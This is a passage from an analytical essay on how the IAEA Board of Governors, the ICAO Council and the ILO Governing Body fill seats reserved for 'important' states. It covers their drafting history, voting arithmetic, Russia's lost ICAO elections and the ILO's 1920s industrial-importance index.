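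The areas also cause trouble because the Statute lists them without saying which countries belong to each. The drafters did not take up a Soviet proposal in 1956 to assign states to areas, and each area group now decides for itself whom to admit. Kazakhstan, which mines more uranium than any other country, spent about thirty years trying to join one and could not stand for an elected seat until the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 General Conference. Mayhew counts twelve members that still have no area. A state without an area could in theory be designated among the world's ten most advanced, but the Board never designated Kazakhstan in those decades, so producing source materials evidently counts for little without other nuclear technology.

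### The bargain of 1955 to 1957

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953. He wanted governments to hand over nuclear material, which the agency would then share out for peaceful uses. The first draft of the seat rule accordingly rewarded contributions. The United States worked on the draft with seven other countries, showed it to the Soviet Union in July 1955 and sent it to 84 governments the following month. It provided for a Board of sixteen:

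- five designated members, the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material;
- five more designated members, chosen from the principal producers and contributors of nuclear material;
- six members elected by the General Conference, with regard to geography and to other contributions.

Forty governments sent comments. Israel complained that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

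Twelve governments met in Washington from February 1956 to revise the draft: Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Portugal, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most agreed that the leading contributors should have designated seats. The separate seats for producers were more controversial. Burma warned of a "monopoly" by a few countries, and Denmark of "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Egypt argued that if seats were awarded for superiority in atomic energy and the production of nuclear material, countries should have to prove that superiority. The drafters didn't include this requirement, and a state can still be designated without proof.

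Belgium, which controlled the Congo's rich uranium mines, defended the producers. It said there would be no agency without them, so they should have seats "as a right accruing to them as producers".

India feared that a few industrially advanced countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before. It was also the first to propose dividing the world into eight areas, and the drafters adopted its list with small changes. The division made the criterion much easier to meet, because a country far behind the United States could now qualify by being ahead of its neighbours. India benefited, since it was the obvious leader in South Asia.

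By the end of the talks, the main criterion had changed from what a state gave the agency to how advanced its atomic technology was. This was fortunate, because the agency never became the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had imagined, and there would have been few deposits to judge states by. But it also meant that a designated member didn't have to contribute anything in return for its seat.

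The producers kept a smaller privilege, and this time the text named the states. Under the original Article VI.A.2, the outgoing Board designated two members from among Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, as "other producers of source materials", and one supplier of technical assistance. None of the three could return in the same category the following year, so the four producers had to alternate in pairs. Czechoslovakia and Portugal sat on the Boards elected in 1957 and 1963, which is consistent with this alternation.

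Eighty-six states discussed the text in New York in the autumn of 1956. The twelve drafters defended it as a "delicate balance" that no one should disturb. The Philippines proposed giving the three producer and supplier seats to elected members instead, but did not insist on a vote. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria tried to guarantee two elected seats for Africa and the Middle East, which then formed a single area. Their amendment failed on a tied vote, according to South Africa's later account.

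### The first Board

The Board that took office in October 1957 had 23 members.

| Category | Members |
|---|---|
| Most advanced in the world (5) | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| Most advanced in an area without one of the five (5) | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
| Named producers (2) | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
| Supplier of technical assistance (1) | Sweden |
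| Elected (10) | Argentina, Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Italy, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, South Korea, Turkey |

The Preparatory Commission designated the first thirteen Board members because there was no outgoing Board to do it. The Commission's twelve named members were the states that had revised the draft in Washington. Eleven of them received designated seats, while the twelfth, Belgium, was waiting its turn for a producer's seat. The other two designated seats went to Japan and Sweden.

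The drafters wrote a criterion that they expected to meet and then helped decide who met it. They did not necessarily choose badly, since the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain already had nuclear weapons, and France and Canada had serious reactor programmes. But when an organisation is founded and everyone knows who is likely to qualify, a criterion may differ little in practice from a list of names, and any difference appears later, when circumstances change.

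An informal promise about the elected seats failed at the first election. Mayhew quotes South Africa's description of a "gentleman's agreement", which not all governments had accepted, that one of the three elected seats not tied to an area would go to Africa and the Middle East. Morocco stood for one of these seats and lost, and the three went to Guatemala, Peru and Turkey. An amendment that took effect in 1963 replaced the promise with a written guarantee of three elected seats for Africa and the Middle East and enlarged the Board to 25 members. The swap between Argentina and Brazil has lasted much longer, probably because both countries gain from it and few others have to cooperate, whereas the promise to Africa and the Middle East depended on a vote by the whole membership.

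### Names against criteria, 1969 to 1970

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. Many more countries would now be subject to the Board's decisions, and they wanted more influence over it. The General Conference asked the Board to review Article VI, and in 1969 the Board formed a committee of all its members to do so.

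In this committee, the United States said openly that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members". The Board had only ten seats for the most advanced states, but Argentina and Brazil shared one of them and were both always on the Board, which may explain the eleventh member.

Pakistan wanted to replace the criterion for these seats. Its delegate argued that if the Board had to have permanent seats, only the nuclear-weapon states could claim them. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. No other country can now meet this criterion, so it works like a list of names. Pakistan's plan would have taken assured seats from countries with large civil programmes, such as Canada and Japan, and from its rival, India.

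The United Arab Republic, as Egypt then called itself, suggested a similar system for a Board of 31, in which nobody would have had to judge how advanced a country was. Four seats would belong to the nuclear-weapon states other than China, whose communist government was not yet in the agency. Regions would share the other 27 seats: twelve for Asia and Africa, seven for Western Europe and other states, five for Latin America and three for Eastern Europe.

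Both plans had the advantage of openly acknowledging a privilege that the existing rule described as the result of a yearly assessment. But they would have tied that privilege to the possession of nuclear weapons just as the NPT was meant to persuade other countries to do without them. They also offered nothing to states like Japan and West Germany, whose nuclear industries would be among the most important for the agency to inspect. Pakistan's proposal found little support, and by June 1970 Pakistan had gone back to a plan with five "most advanced" members and further members for areas not otherwise covered. Belgium wanted to keep a criterion but base it on measures such as installed nuclear power capacity.

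By February 1970 the committee had eight competing proposals. The most popular, an Italian plan, eventually had 27 sponsors. It kept the words "most advanced" but raised the number of states counted as world leaders in atomic technology from five to nine.

This change of number led to an argument about which countries would gain seats. Czechoslovakia objected that the plan gave "undue weight to Western Europe in the permanent seats". It joined Poland and Hungary in proposing seven world leaders instead of nine, which Poland said would avoid giving Western Europe two additional permanent seats. As they had predicted, West Germany and Italy were both among the designated members after the amendment took effect. The number in a criterion can therefore matter as much as its wording, because governments that know the likely ranking have a good idea of which countries a larger number will add.

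The Board could not agree and sent five proposals to the General Conference without a recommendation. In the autumn of 1970 the conference approved the revised Italian plan by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. It came into force on 1 June 1973 and gave the Board 34 members, twelve of them designated. The number of seats for the world's most advanced states later rose from nine to ten, which made room for China to take its seat in 1984.

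The 1973 amendment also abolished the separate seats for producers and suppliers of technical assistance. The Statute had named Belgium as a producer until then, although Belgium's uranium had come from the Congo, which became independent in 1960. The main criterion still referred to source materials, so uranium mining could still count in any country's favour. Unlike the Security Council's permanent members, the four named producers had no veto over amendments, so the other members could remove their privilege by the ordinary procedure.

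### What thirteen votes can do

Each Board member has one vote, so the power of the designated members depends on their number and on the majority that a decision requires. A two-thirds decision needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, so a group with more than one-third of those votes can block it. If all 35 members vote, a decision needs 24 votes and twelve members can block it. The thirteen designated members can therefore block any two-thirds decision if they all vote against it, with one vote to spare.

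The group has become weaker since 1957, as these figures for a full vote show.

| Board from | Members | Designated | Votes for a simple majority | Votes for two thirds | Votes to block two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 23 | 13 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 1963 | 25 | 13 | 13 | 17 | 9 |
| 1973 | 34 | 12 | 18 | 23 | 12 |
| 1984 | 35 | 13 | 18 | 24 | 12 |

Until 1973 the designated members, including the producers and the supplier of technical assistance, had a simple majority and could have renewed their own seats without any votes from elected members. The 1973 amendment ended that majority but left them with exactly enough votes to block a decision requiring two-thirds.

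Few decisions need two thirds, however. The IAEA rules require it for:

- the amount of the budget;
- the appointment of the Director General, who heads the agency;
- reopening a proposal within four months of its adoption or rejection;
- changing or suspending the Board's own rules;
- amendments to a proposal that itself needs two thirds, and separate votes on its parts;
- any other kind of question for which the Board, by simple majority, decides to require it.

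A simple majority decides all other questions, including whether a country has broken its commitments on nuclear material. When every member votes, the designated members need the support of five others to pass or block a decision.

Abstentions don't count as votes, which can decide a close case. In July 2009 the Board chose Yukiya Amano of Japan as Director General by 23 votes to 11, with one abstention. He needed two thirds of the 34 votes cast, so 23 was just enough. If the abstaining member had voted against him, he would have needed 24.

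The designated members could also block the Board's decisions by all staying away. A quorum is two thirds of the governors, or 24, and there are only 22 elected members, so the Board could not decide anything, even by simple majority.

A boycott by all thirteen is very unlikely, since they would have to include the United States, China and Russia. The Board generally meets five times a year, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors*, and reaches most decisions by consensus. It votes mainly on disputes about particular countries. Resolutions on Iran passed by 25 votes to 2 in June 2020 and by 19 to 3 in June 2025, when the Board found the country in breach of its safeguards obligations. In March 2022 a resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine passed by 26 votes to 2. Russia and China voted against all three. In the Security Council, either could have vetoed such a resolution.

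The Western states are a more realistic blocking group. In 2025–26 they had exactly the twelve votes needed, from eight designated members (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) and the four elected members from Western Europe. They had the same twelve in 1973, with Italy in place of the Netherlands.

Governments were aware of such calculations. In 1985 Spain proposed a Board of 44, and Belgium praised the plan because it preserved the "blocking third", without which no reform "had any chance of success". Two thirds of 44, rounded up, is 30, so fifteen members could block a decision. Spain's plan provided two designated seats for North America and seven for Western Europe, plus four elected Western European seats. Adding Japan and Australia also gives fifteen. Belgium didn't name the countries it had in mind in the quoted remark, but the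 match is unlikely to be an accident. Members of any treaty body that requires a special majority are probably tempted to make the same calculation, and may then resist a fairer distribution of seats because of one or two votes.

### Why the designated members stay

From 2015, Iran repeatedly complained about the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of states with advanced nuclear technology. "Quasi-permanent" is accurate, but "self-perpetuating", which was literally true of the first Boards, is now only partly true. If every member votes, the designated members need votes from at least five elected members to renew their seats, and the twenty-two elected members could outvote them every June.

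The elected members have little reason to try to replace a designated state. Most will be off the Board within two years, and the agency depends on the designated states for money, expertise and equipment. A majority that wanted to replace one of them would also have to argue that some other country was more advanced. Although the criterion is vague and doesn't force the Board to choose correctly, it protects the designated states by making an obviously political choice harder to defend.

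In 1977 the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, objected to the bar on immediate re-election. It correctly argued that the bar treated elected members worse than designated ones. It also claimed that no other international organisation had such a rule, but the UN Charter imposes one on the Security Council's elected members. The United States and Canada opposed lifting the bar. Without it, larger countries in each area could have kept the elected seats too, so the bar also protects smaller states' chances of being elected.

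The system leads to long waits for a seat. Pakistan calculated in 1977 that countries in Africa and in the Middle East and South Asia waited more than nine years on average, compared with less than six elsewhere. Membership has since grown to about 180, and only eleven elected seats are filled each year. If the 167 or so members without a designated seat took strict turns, each would serve two years in about every fifteen.

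Some countries can serve consecutive terms because the bar on immediate re-election doesn't apply to the two floating seats. South Korea won election in 2021 and again in 2023, which the Statute permits only if it held a floating seat for one of those terms.

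## What happens when all members vote on which states are most important, as at ICAO?

ICAO lets all 193 member states vote on which of them matter most to aviation, whereas the IAEA leaves a similar judgment to its board of 35 governments. For more than forty years, the large aviation states won so reliably that the method of choosing them seemed to make little difference, but in 2022 the members did not re-elect Russia.

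### The three-part ballot

Under its rules, the ICAO Assembly holds a separate election for each of the three kinds of state in Article 50(b) of the Chicago Convention. Under Rule 55, it first chooses the states of chief importance in air transport (Part I). Immediately afterwards it chooses those that contribute most to navigation facilities, such as radar, radio beacons and control centres (Part II). A few days later it fills the geographic seats (Part III). In 2025, according to ICAO's minutes, the Assembly allotted 11 places to Part I, 12 to Part II and 13 to Part III.

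States choose which part to stand in, and nobody checks whether a candidate fits that part's description. A state that loses in Part I goes forward to Part II unless it asks not to. If it loses there too, it can still stand in Part III.

Each member may vote for as many candidates as there are places. To win, a candidate needs votes from more than half the states that cast a ballot. If there are only as many candidates as places, a voter can support all of them, or leave one out without supporting a rival. Members are then in effect voting on each candidate separately, so a state can lose even though nobody is running against it.

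### From named powers to a vote

The convention's drafters met in Chicago in November 1944, a few weeks after the Dumbarton Oaks talks on the UN. In one of the drafts before them, the United States proposed an executive council with guaranteed seats for itself, the Soviet Union, the British Commonwealth, Brazil, China and France. Regional groups of states would elect the other members. The list was almost the same as the one Roosevelt had considered for the Security Council, which also included Brazil.

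The conference dropped the plan to name states in the treaty. The Soviet Union had recalled its delegation just before the opening to protest the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, so a list of names would have included a power that might never join. The delegates kept a seat open for it on the interim council they elected in Chicago, an arrangement that was easier to undo than a name in a treaty. The Soviet Union did not join until 1970.

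The stakes were also lower than at the UN. Britain and Canada wanted an international authority that could allocate routes and limit the number of flights. The United States refused, and the new organisation got the power to set technical standards but very little control over the airline business. Losing a vote in such a council would harm a large aviation state much less than losing one in a Security Council that could impose sanctions. This must have made an open election easier to accept, though it doesn't prove why the delegates preferred a criterion.

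The phrase they chose, "chief importance in air transport", resembles one in the 1919 constitution of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which reserved seats for states "of chief industrial importance". But the ILO's governing body decides which states meet that criterion, while under the Chicago text the plenary decides.

At first, states competed for the Part I seats. ICAO's lists of candidates since 1947 make it possible to work out who lost, because unsuccessful candidates usually reappear in the next part. In 1947 eleven states stood for eight places, and Argentina, Australia and China lost. China had a permanent seat on the Security Council, but ICAO's members evidently did not think it was one of the eight leading states in air transport. All three then won places in Part II.

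In 1956 there were fifteen candidates for the eight places. The Soviet Union first stood in 1971 and won, and Australia dropped to Part II. Australia returned in 1974, replacing the Netherlands, which had taken a newly created place the year before. No state has taken a Part I place from another since. When China moved up from Part II in 2004, the Assembly raised the number of Part I places from ten to eleven, so no state had to leave.

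### Do the winners match the traffic?

The members' choices can be compared with ICAO's own statistics, which rank states by the traffic of their airlines. Traffic is measured in tonne-kilometres, the weight of the passengers, freight and mail multiplied by the distance flown. In recent years the United States has come first, China second and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) third. The first two sit in Part I. The UAE won its seat in 2025 in the category ICAO describes as states "ensuring geographic representation", which also includes Belize and Mali.

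The other eight states elected to Part I in 2025 vary widely in airline traffic. Britain, Germany and Japan rank high, and France and Canada are not far behind. Australia and Brazil are lower, and Italy is well outside the top twenty. India and Singapore, in Part II, and Qatar and South Korea, in Part III, all have more traffic than Brazil and several times as much as Italy.

Counting airport passengers instead would help Italy, because foreign airlines such as Ireland's Ryanair carry many of its passengers. But Spain, which sits in Part II, would still be ahead, because its airports handled about 309 million passengers in 2024 and Italy's handled about 219 million.

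Voters never had to choose between Italy and any of these states, so they did not elect it in preference to them. ICAO's *Candidatures for election to the Council* (2025) lists only the ten sitting members of Part I and Russia as candidates for the eleven places in Part I. India, Singapore and Spain stood only in Part II, which had twelve candidates for twelve places. The UAE, Qatar and South Korea stood only in Part III.

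This restraint is more likely due to how little a challenge would bring than to fear of losing altogether, since an unsuccessful candidate gets another chance in the later parts. A Part III member has the same vote as the United States, so the UAE would gain prestige from moving up but no extra power, and it might offend the state it displaced. In 2025 it might not have displaced anyone, because Russia had already lost once and could easily lose again. The UAE's decision not to stand in Part I suggests that being called a state of chief importance is worth less than the wording implies.

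Regional agreements explain other oddities. Several groups of smaller European countries take turns on the Council. *Assembly elects eight European States to the new ICAO Council*, published by the European Civil Aviation Conference, identifies Denmark, Poland and Switzerland as the candidates of three such groups. In 2025, Denmark and Switzerland won Part II seats, while Iceland and Austria left the Council after holding Part II seats since 2022. Iceland and Denmark have a good claim to be large providers of navigation facilities, because they run services across much of the North Atlantic. But Switzerland is unlikely to have overtaken Austria as a provider in the same year that its turn came.

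The members don't apply the geographic criterion literally either. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar already sat on the Council when Oman joined in November 2026, though a single seat would be enough to represent the Gulf. Oman won one of the four seats created by that year's enlargement. Ethiopia and Türkiye received 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026).

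Under the outgoing arrangements, none of the four states had a seat, although Türkiye's airlines carry more traffic than those of several Part I members. The Council recommended filling all the new places under Part III, but only until 2028, when the Assembly will have to divide forty seats among the three parts. The Assembly could then add the UAE or India to Part I without removing anyone, as it did with China.

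### Russia's defeats

On 1 October 2022, seven months after invading Ukraine, Russia stood for re-election in Part I. It needed 86 votes and received 80, as FlightGlobal reported. Each of the other ten candidates received more than 140.

Russia asked for another ballot. According to NDTV, the French delegate replied that countries do not ask for another vote at home when they dislike the result. But Russia had a reasonable case, because under Rule 60, if too few candidates reach a majority, "there shall be another ballot" among the unsuccessful ones to fill the remaining places. Russia was the only unsuccessful candidate, and one place remained.

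The rule makes sense when several candidates have split the vote. With a single candidate, it could have required the members to keep voting on Russia until they elected it. The Assembly avoided this by using its power to set the number of places. It reduced Part I from eleven seats to ten and increased Part III from thirteen to fourteen, which left no vacancy in Part I for Russia to fill. ICAO records an understanding that this decision would not set a precedent, but the Assembly did the same thing three years later.

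In September 2025 Russia received 87 of the 93 votes it needed, and the Assembly again refused a repeat ballot, according to The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025). Russia's transport ministry said its support was growing among the BRICS countries and in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

The totals hardly support this. The threshold was 86 in 2022, so 170 or 171 states voted, and 93 in 2025, so 184 or 185 did. Russia gained seven votes, but about fourteen more states voted, so its share stayed at about 47 per cent.

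Russia then tried for a geographic seat. ICAO's list for Part III contains fifteen candidates for the fourteen places, and Russia was the only one not elected. In November 2026 it did not stand for any of the four new places. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called Russia's isolation a direct result of its war, according to Ukrinform's *В МЗС прокоментували відмову Росії від балотування до ICAO*. Russia may also have expected to lose. Indonesia, which received the fewest votes of the four winners, had the support of 110 of the 158 states that voted, a total that Anadolu Agency's *Türkiye, Uluslararası Sivil Havacılık Örgütü Konsey üyeliğine seçildi* (2026) gives. That is about 70 per cent, far more than Russia had received in either of its Part I elections.

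The Russian delegate complained in 2022 that the result had "nothing to do with Russia's position in the field of civil aviation". He was right on this narrow point. Russian airlines carry more than 100 million passengers a year, and the shortest routes between Europe and much of East Asia cross Russian airspace. Russia has at least as strong a claim as Italy to be a state of chief importance in air transport.

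The votes seem to reflect governments' general attitudes to Russia. In October 2023, Russia received 83 votes in the UN General Assembly's secret ballot for seats on the Human Rights Council, an election that had nothing to do with aviation. That total lies between its two totals at ICAO.

### One state in six governing bodies

Since 2022 many of the same governments have had to decide, or could have decided, whether Russia should keep its seat on several other governing bodies, and the outcomes differ sharply.

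| Governing body | Seat rule for Russia | Deciding body | Outcome to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Named permanent seat | Nobody; the text settles it | Kept its seat and veto |
| IAEA Board of Governors | "Most advanced" in atomic technology | The outgoing Board | Kept its seat every year, despite protests |
| ILO Governing Body | One of ten states of chief industrial importance | The Governing Body | Kept its seat |
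| ICAO Council | Chief importance in air transport | The Assembly, by secret ballot | Lost in 2022 and 2025; did not stand in 2026 |
| Council of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Largest interest in providing international shipping services | The Assembly, by secret ballot | Lost in 2023 and 2025 |
| Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | A seat for Eastern Europe, with some preference for large chemical industries | The Conference of all members | Lost in 2023 and 2024 |

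The IMO, the UN agency for shipping, has a system much like ICAO's. Its members elect a Council of forty every two years in three categories:

- ten states with the largest interest in providing international shipping services;
- ten other states with the largest interest in international seaborne trade;
- twenty states with special interests in maritime transport or navigation, chosen so that all the major regions have a seat.

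Russia sat in the first category until the end of 2023, when Liberia took its place. Liberia has one of the world's two largest ship registers, while Russia's merchant fleet is fairly small, so the members could have reached this result by applying the criterion honestly. That can't explain Russia's loss at ICAO, where no other state was competing for its seat.

Five of the six bodies fill Russia's seat by some kind of criterion. Russia kept two of those seats and lost three, so the use of a criterion is not enough to predict the outcome. In all six bodies, Russia lost its seat if all the members voted and kept it if a smaller board decided or the treaty named Russia.

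Russia kept its seats on the smaller boards, the IAEA Board and the ILO Governing Body, even though both had enough votes against it to take those seats away. The IAEA Board deplored the invasion of Ukraine by a large majority, and a simple majority would have been enough to leave Russia off the list of designated members. The ILO Governing Body also condemned the invasion in March 2022 and suspended technical cooperation with Russia.

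A state is much easier to remove if it needs a fresh majority every few years than if it keeps its seat until a majority votes to remove it. At ICAO, governments that want a state removed only have to leave its name off a secret ballot, without explaining why. To remove Russia at the IAEA, they would have to challenge the list openly and dispute Russia's standing in nuclear technology. At the ILO, they would have to reopen a list that otherwise continues unchanged.

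The organisations' work could also explain part of the difference. Russia has occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant since March 2022, and IAEA staff have been stationed there since that September. They need Russia's consent to move around the site, which gives the Board a good reason to avoid a fight over Russia's seat. The six cases are also not independent, because they involve one state and one war, and Ukraine and its allies campaigned in all the elections. The pattern is strong evidence about how Russia's seats survived, but weaker evidence about what would happen to another major power.

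The usual contrast between rigid names and flexible criteria is weaker than it seems, because the effect of a criterion depends on who applies it. A board of insiders can use one to protect a powerful state almost as well as a name does, but when the whole membership votes, the same state can lose even though it still meets the criterion.

### A proper sanction or a costly loss?

Supporters of Russia's exclusion argue that Russia broke the rules the ICAO Council exists to uphold. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russia kept several hundred aircraft that its airlines had leased from foreign companies and put many of them on its own register. The Chicago Convention does not allow an aircraft to be validly registered in two states. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia loses bid to secure seat on UN aviation authority council* (2025) quotes Ukrainian minister Oleksii Kuleba as saying that a country that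 operates uncertified aircraft and interferes with GPS cannot help govern international aviation. According to GDN Online, US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked how members could admit a state that was making the airspace more dangerous.

In May 2025 the ICAO Council also found that Russia had breached the convention when a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Russia denies responsibility and has appealed to the International Court of Justice.

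Before the 2022 vote, the EU's transport commissioner, Adina Vălean, said that it was "not about politics" (ch-aviation, *Russia loses ICAO governing council re-election bid*). Her claim is partly persuasive, because Russia's conduct affected aviation directly, and an organisation that sets safety rules loses credibility if one of its council members openly ignores them. The UK government's *Update on the International Civil Aviation Organization Council elections 2025* (2025) likewise says that Britain will use its seat to hold states that violate ICAO's rules to account.

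However, an election is an odd way to punish a state. Bulin writes in *Russia was not admitted to the Council* that Russia lost its seat in 2022 for confiscating leased aircraft. Some governments may well have withheld their votes for that reason, but others may have been thinking of the war or of a favour they owed Ukraine's allies, and a secret ballot does not record reasons. The result contains no finding of fact and does not specify what Russia would have to do to return.

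Article 88 of the Chicago Convention requires the Assembly to suspend the voting power of a state that it finds in default under the convention's rules on disputes. But an appeal suspends most Council decisions, including the one on MH17, so this penalty could take years to impose. The election was quicker but gave Russia fewer safeguards. Its advantage over an indefinite suspension is that Russia gets another chance every three years without anyone having to lift a penalty.

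Russia's transport ministry takes the opposite view and says that its exclusion "damages the authority and effectiveness of the organisation". The ministry is hardly neutral, but its argument deserves serious consideration. ICAO has no police force and depends on states to apply its standards. Russia controls a huge airspace, and a government that feels shut out may share less information or stop following rules it had no part in making. Russia also loses more than a vote, because delegations from Council members fill ICAO's standing committees on subjects such as security, finance and the environment.

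There is little sign so far that losing its seat has made Russia less cooperative. The most expensive disruption to aviation began while Russia was still on the Council. In early 2022 it closed its airspace to airlines from 36 countries in response to similar bans on its own aircraft, so neither holding the seat nor losing it can explain the closure. Finnair's flights from Helsinki to Tokyo now take about thirteen hours instead of nine and a half.

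Russia has also stayed in ICAO. Its aviation regulator said in 2022 that it would continue to work with the organisation and described the defeat as "political and temporary". In December 2024, an Azerbaijani airliner damaged by a Russian air-defence missile crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. Russian experts took part in the investigation, which Kazakhstan led under ICAO's rules. RT's *Россия рассчитывает на повышение эффективности Совета ИКАО после расширения* (2026) reports that, after the 2026 election, the Russian foreign ministry said it hoped the larger Council would be more professional and effective. The ministry complained about politicised decisions, but Russia was contesting the MH17 ruling through the appeal that the convention provides, so it probably did not intend to leave.

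There is just as little evidence that exclusion has improved Russia's behaviour. Interference with satellite navigation around the Baltic Sea became more frequent after the first defeat. In June 2025 Lithuania and thirteen other EU countries wrote to the European Commission about it, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications' *Russia blocked from ICAO Council* (2025). Russia denies causing the interference. Some Russian airlines and insurers have since paid foreign owners for leased aircraft, but they had financial reasons to settle that were unrelated to the Council seat.

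Russia's absence also did little to change what the Council could decide. Russia had one vote out of 36 and no veto. In the MH17 case it could not have voted even as a Council member, because Article 84 bars a party to a dispute from voting on it.

These effects cover only four years, and the harm from exclusion may appear slowly, for example if Russia stops sending experts to technical meetings or builds separate arrangements with friendly states. ICAO was also fairly well placed to take the risk, because most of its standards work can continue without Russia's consent. An organisation that has to send inspectors into a country every week depends much more directly on that country's government.

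## Can importance be measured, and who settles a dispute about it?

ICAO's voters can ignore the traffic statistics, and the IAEA's Board chooses the "most advanced" states without publishing any statistics. Several organisations have tried to make such choices less political by measuring importance. Governments could often roughly agree on what to count, but found it much harder to agree on how to add up the results.

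### The ILO's index, 1919 to 1922

The Paris peace conference of 1919 created the ILO, which sets international labour standards. Britain at first wanted the five main victors of the First World War to have permanent seats on the ILO's Governing Body, as they did on the League Council. Belgium's delegate, Émile Vandervelde, did not think winning a war qualified a state to run a labour organisation. Britain then proposed eight seats for the states "of chief industrial importance".

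The treaty text, in the Office of the Historian's *Chapter I.—Organisation (Art. 387 to 399)*, gave eight of the twelve government seats to states chosen for their industrial importance. Employers and workers had six seats each. The text did not define industrial importance, but it said the League Council would decide "any question" about which states qualified.

A committee in London worked out a definition. As Gidney, in *The Development Dichotomy*, recounts, it chose seven measures. Four were about size:

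- the number of industrial workers;
- the horsepower used in industry;
- the length of the railways;
- the size of the merchant fleet.

The other three were ratios: industrial workers as a share of the population, horsepower per head, and railway length relative to the country's area. On each measure the leading state received 100 points and the others received points in proportion. Workers, horsepower and shipping counted double, so a state could score at most 1,000:

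score = 2 × (workers + horsepower + shipping) + railways + the three ratios

The ILO's figures from 1921 leave out the United States, which had not joined. They put the other leading states in this order.

| State | Score | Points from the three ratios | One of the eight in 1919 | One of the eight after the 1922 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 854.5 | 194.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | 578.7 | 144.5 | Yes | Yes |
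| France | 523.6 | 149.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | 291.1 | 118.7 | No | Yes |
| Italy | 282.4 | 89.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Belgium | 274.4 | 209.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | 254.2 | 59.2 | Yes | Yes |
| India | 252.5 | 13.8 | No | Yes |
| Switzerland | 213.5 | 176.4 | Yes | No |
| Norway | 207.1 | 150.9 | No | No |

The ratios greatly affected the ranking. On the four measures of size alone, India would have come fourth in this table, while Belgium earned three quarters of its points from the ratios. A dense railway network does not obviously make a country important to the world's industry. The ratios make more sense if the aim was to find the most developed countries, which the ILO's founders expected to lead the way in labour law, but the treaty's criterion was "importance".

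The committee did not use the index to choose the first eight states. Malcolm Delevingne, its British member, admitted that it had hardly any statistics before the ILO's first conference in Washington. It had picked the states "popularly supposed to be of chief industrial importance". It included Switzerland for its historic role in promoting labour regulation, and Japan partly because it was a great power. When the United States stayed out, the Governing Body lent the American seat to Denmark, which later scored only 119 on the index.

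### India's protest

India was a British colony but also a founding member of the ILO in its own right. Its delegation protested within days of the first selection. Edwin Montagu, the British minister responsible for India, argued that the seats should depend on how many workers the ILO's rules would affect.

The ranking depended heavily on who counted as an industrial worker. India claimed 20 million, but the ILO excluded artisans and most farm workers and accepted only 8 million. If the index had used India's own figure and left the other states' figures alone, India would have scored about 340 points and come fourth instead of eighth.

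The delegation also pointed out that the League treated India as a first-class state when it calculated contributions, and threatened to pay less. The complaint was fair, since the League ranked India lower when it allocated seats.

Both sides were thinking about votes as well as industry. British civil servants ran India's campaign, and a seat for India would give the British Empire another vote. The American delegate opposed seats for India and Canada because they would give the Empire more votes.

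The League Council took up the complaint at San Sebastián in the summer of 1920. Britain supported India, while France and Italy, which both held seats, asked for better measures. The Council left the Governing Body as it was until 1922. In the meantime, an ILO committee seriously considered replacing the criterion with a list of named states, like the League's own, which would have guaranteed seats to Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and, if it joined, the United States.

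Instead the committee turned to Corrado Gini, the Italian statistician best known for his measure of inequality. Gini proposed counting the workers who needed international protection, migrants, net production and foreign trade, each paired with a ratio. The committee thought his measures were better than the original ones, but that the data were too difficult to collect. India, for example, could not calculate its total production or private wealth. India also objected to his use of pre-war figures, because the war had damaged its economy less than those of other countries. The committee went back to the seven measures of 1919.

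Even with the measures settled, the committee could combine them in two ways. Adding up the points put India eighth. Ranking the states on each measure and combining the ranks put it eleventh, behind Sweden, Czechoslovakia and the Netherlands. Ranking hurts a country like India because it ignores the size of the gaps between states. On merchant shipping, for example, Sweden scored about 6 points out of 100 and India 1, a difference that hardly affects a total but amounts to eight places in a ranking.

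The League Council ruled in the autumn of 1922. The New Zealand Herald's *The League of Nations* (1922) reported that India had won a seat, Switzerland had lost one, and Poland had failed to get one despite French support. The British Empire now held three of the eight seats. The eight seat holders were exactly the top eight in the index.

The index did not settle the dispute by itself, because people still had to choose what to measure, how to define it and how to add up the results. The Council was not a neutral judge either, because four of its members, Britain, France, Italy and Japan, also held seats on the Governing Body. But the figures limited what the Council could plausibly decide. France had a weak case because Poland's score was less than half of India's.

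### The ILO's rule today

The ILO outlived the League and had to replace the League Council as arbiter. Under Article 7 of its constitution, the Governing Body now decides "as occasion requires" which states are of chief industrial importance. An impartial committee must examine every question about their selection before the Governing Body decides. A state that disagrees can appeal to the International Labour Conference, the ILO's plenary, but the new list applies until the Conference rules on the appeal.

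This division of labour is sensible because experts assess the evidence, a political body takes responsibility for the decision, and the whole membership can correct it. Its weakness is that there is no set deadline for the next assessment. The Governing Body decides when to hold it, and the ten current holders of the seats have ten of that body's 56 votes.

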